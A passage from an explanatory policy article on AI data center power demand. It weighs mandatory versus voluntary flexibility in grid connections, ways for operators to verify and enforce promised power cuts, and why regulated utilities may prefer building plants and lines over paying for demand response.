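Data center companies mostly favor faster connection. Advanced Energy United, an industry association, calls a commitment to flexible operation a "promising" compromise for companies that want to connect quickly (*FERC Tells Grid Operators to Make it Easier to Connect Data Centers*). OpenAI's requests fit this approach. If every campus had to accept power cuts, OpenAI's offer would be less valuable, because flexibility couldn't move a campus up the queue.

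The best argument for a compulsory rule is that small cuts are much easier than large ones. Suppose a grid with ten 1,000 MW campuses is short by 1,000 MW. If only one campus has agreed to cuts, it has to shut down completely. If all ten must take part, each cuts its power by 10%, a reduction the London cluster sustained for more than ten hours. A voluntary system also rewards companies that refuse, since they benefit from a more reliable grid without giving up any computing.

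Companies can reply that an equal cut disrupts some campuses more than others. A campus that trains models can pause work that a campus answering users can't. To address this, regulators could require each campus to provide a certain amount of flexibility but let it pay another campus to provide it instead, as long as both can relieve the same shortage.

Consumer advocates care more about what the utility builds and who pays for it. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) first recommends using better forecasts to avoid overbuilding, and then making large customers pay for the grid expansion they cause. Flexibility helps avoid overbuilding, but it can let a data center pay for less of the expansion it causes if it gets a discount for power cuts that don't reduce what the utility builds.

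*Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a Duke University report for state regulators, links flexibility to rules that have large customers bring their own capacity. Under such rules, a 1,000 MW campus that agreed to cut 300 MW might have to bring only 700 MW plus reserves. This would reward companies for flexibility without relying on the utility to pass on the savings. The federal government is already encouraging technology companies to bring their own supply through the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which, according to the Department of Energy, commits companies to "build, bring, or buy" new power for their needs.

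The biggest risk of strict rules is that companies will avoid them. A campus that builds its own gas plant and never connects to the grid can't help during a shortage, and a state that acts alone may lose projects to its neighbors. But a company that has spent billions on a site can't easily leave, so regulators have the most power before construction starts.

### Can a grid operator rely on the promise?

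Grid planners won't grant service based on a promised power profile they can't verify, according to Sharma Frank. She adds that data center operators often lack the data to prove how their sites will run, and that neither side has all the tools to enforce an agreement.

A limit on total power is the easiest promise to check. If a campus agrees to stay below 700 MW, the operator only has to read the meter. A promise to *reduce* demand by 300 MW is harder to check because it depends on how much the campus would have used otherwise, which the campus has an incentive to exaggerate. A limit also suits the transmission lines in the example above, which can overload even after the campus cuts its demand if they still carry too much power.

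A meter reading still comes too late if the campus ignores the instruction. The operator would find out within minutes, but might then have to cut off 300 MW of homes and businesses. There are several ways to reduce that risk:

- **Tests:** the utility can order cuts without warning before it grants full service, then repeat the tests every year. These would show whether the equipment works, but a company might still behave differently when its computers are busier.
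- **Early instructions:** the operator can call for the cut an hour before it needs it. If only 200 MW of the 300 MW arrives, it has time to find the rest. This works only for a forecast peak.
- **Penalties:** PJM's transmission owners told FERC they expected to propose financial penalties for customers that exceed their limits. For a four-hour cut of 300 MW, about $1.1 million of computing revenue would be at stake.
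- **Direct control:** the campus can put 300 MW of computers behind separate circuit breakers that the operator can open. This is the most reliable option but also the most disruptive.

Using software to cut power demand, with breakers as a backup if the software fails, would probably work best. The company would then have a strong reason to respond on time, because otherwise the breakers would shut off a whole block of computers at once. Where demand must fall within minutes, a utility seems unlikely to forgo building a new power line without an arrangement like this.

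Sharma Frank wants utilities to publish their standards so companies can design a campus to meet them from the start. In return, planners would count the flexibility in their studies. Power Magazine similarly proposes a "reciprocal compact" in which large customers get faster service in exchange for enforceable flexibility. The Georgia contract may contain strong tests and penalties, but they're secret, so other utilities can't copy them.

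### Why a utility might prefer to build

A regulated utility earns a profit on the money it invests in power plants and lines. It usually passes operating costs, including payments for demand response, on to customers without adding a profit. It therefore has a reason to prefer building a plant to paying a customer to use less power.

Suppose a utility is choosing between a new $2 billion gas plant and an agreement that would make the plant unnecessary. If shareholders provide half the money for the plant and regulators allow them a 10% return, they earn about $100 million in the plant's first year, whereas they earn nothing from the agreement.

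*Making Flexibility Bankable* (2026), by consultants at Alvarez & Marsal, finds that utilities that own their power plants have responded to rising demand mainly by adding supply. This is consistent with their incentive to build but doesn't prove that the incentive is the cause. Utilities also have a legal duty to serve their customers, and they take the blame for blackouts. A utility that skipped a plant because a data center promised to cut its demand would still be blamed if the data center broke that promise and the power went out.

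Some utilities have a financial reason to want flexible data centers. A utility that can't get new plants or lines quickly enough can sign up customers sooner, and sell more electricity, if those customers agree to cut their demand when the grid is strained. This may be true of Georgia Power, whose contract with OpenAI took it about 1 GW past its recently approved capacity. Such a utility might welcome flexible customers and still build everything it can.

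Regulators could change the incentive by letting the utility keep part of the saving. If customers would have paid $200 million a year for the plant in the example, a 20% share would give shareholders $40 million a year. Building the plant would earn them $100 million a year, but they would have to invest $1 billion. If they could earn 8%, or $80 million a year, on a similar investment elsewhere, building the plant would leave them only $20 million a year better off, so the $40 million should be enough. The regulator would have to confirm that the utility avoided building the plant; otherwise customers would pay for both the reward and the plant.

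The same problem affects transmission. Many utilities in PJM own lines but no power plants, so they profit from building lines. *How Electric Utilities Can Lead Through the Affordability Crisis* argues that regulators must change how they reward utilities. It also says that some equipment can increase what existing lines carry by up to 25%. In the earlier example, a 17% increase would let the two remaining lines carry the full 2,100 MW, so the campus could connect without a fourth line and without cutting its demand.

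The gain is often smaller on hot, still days, when lines can't cool as easily and demand may be at its peak. Even so, a connection study should compare this option with a new line and a flexible campus. In its June orders, FERC told grid operators to address alternative transmission technologies, but a utility that earns more from a new line still has little reason to look hard for a cheaper alternative.
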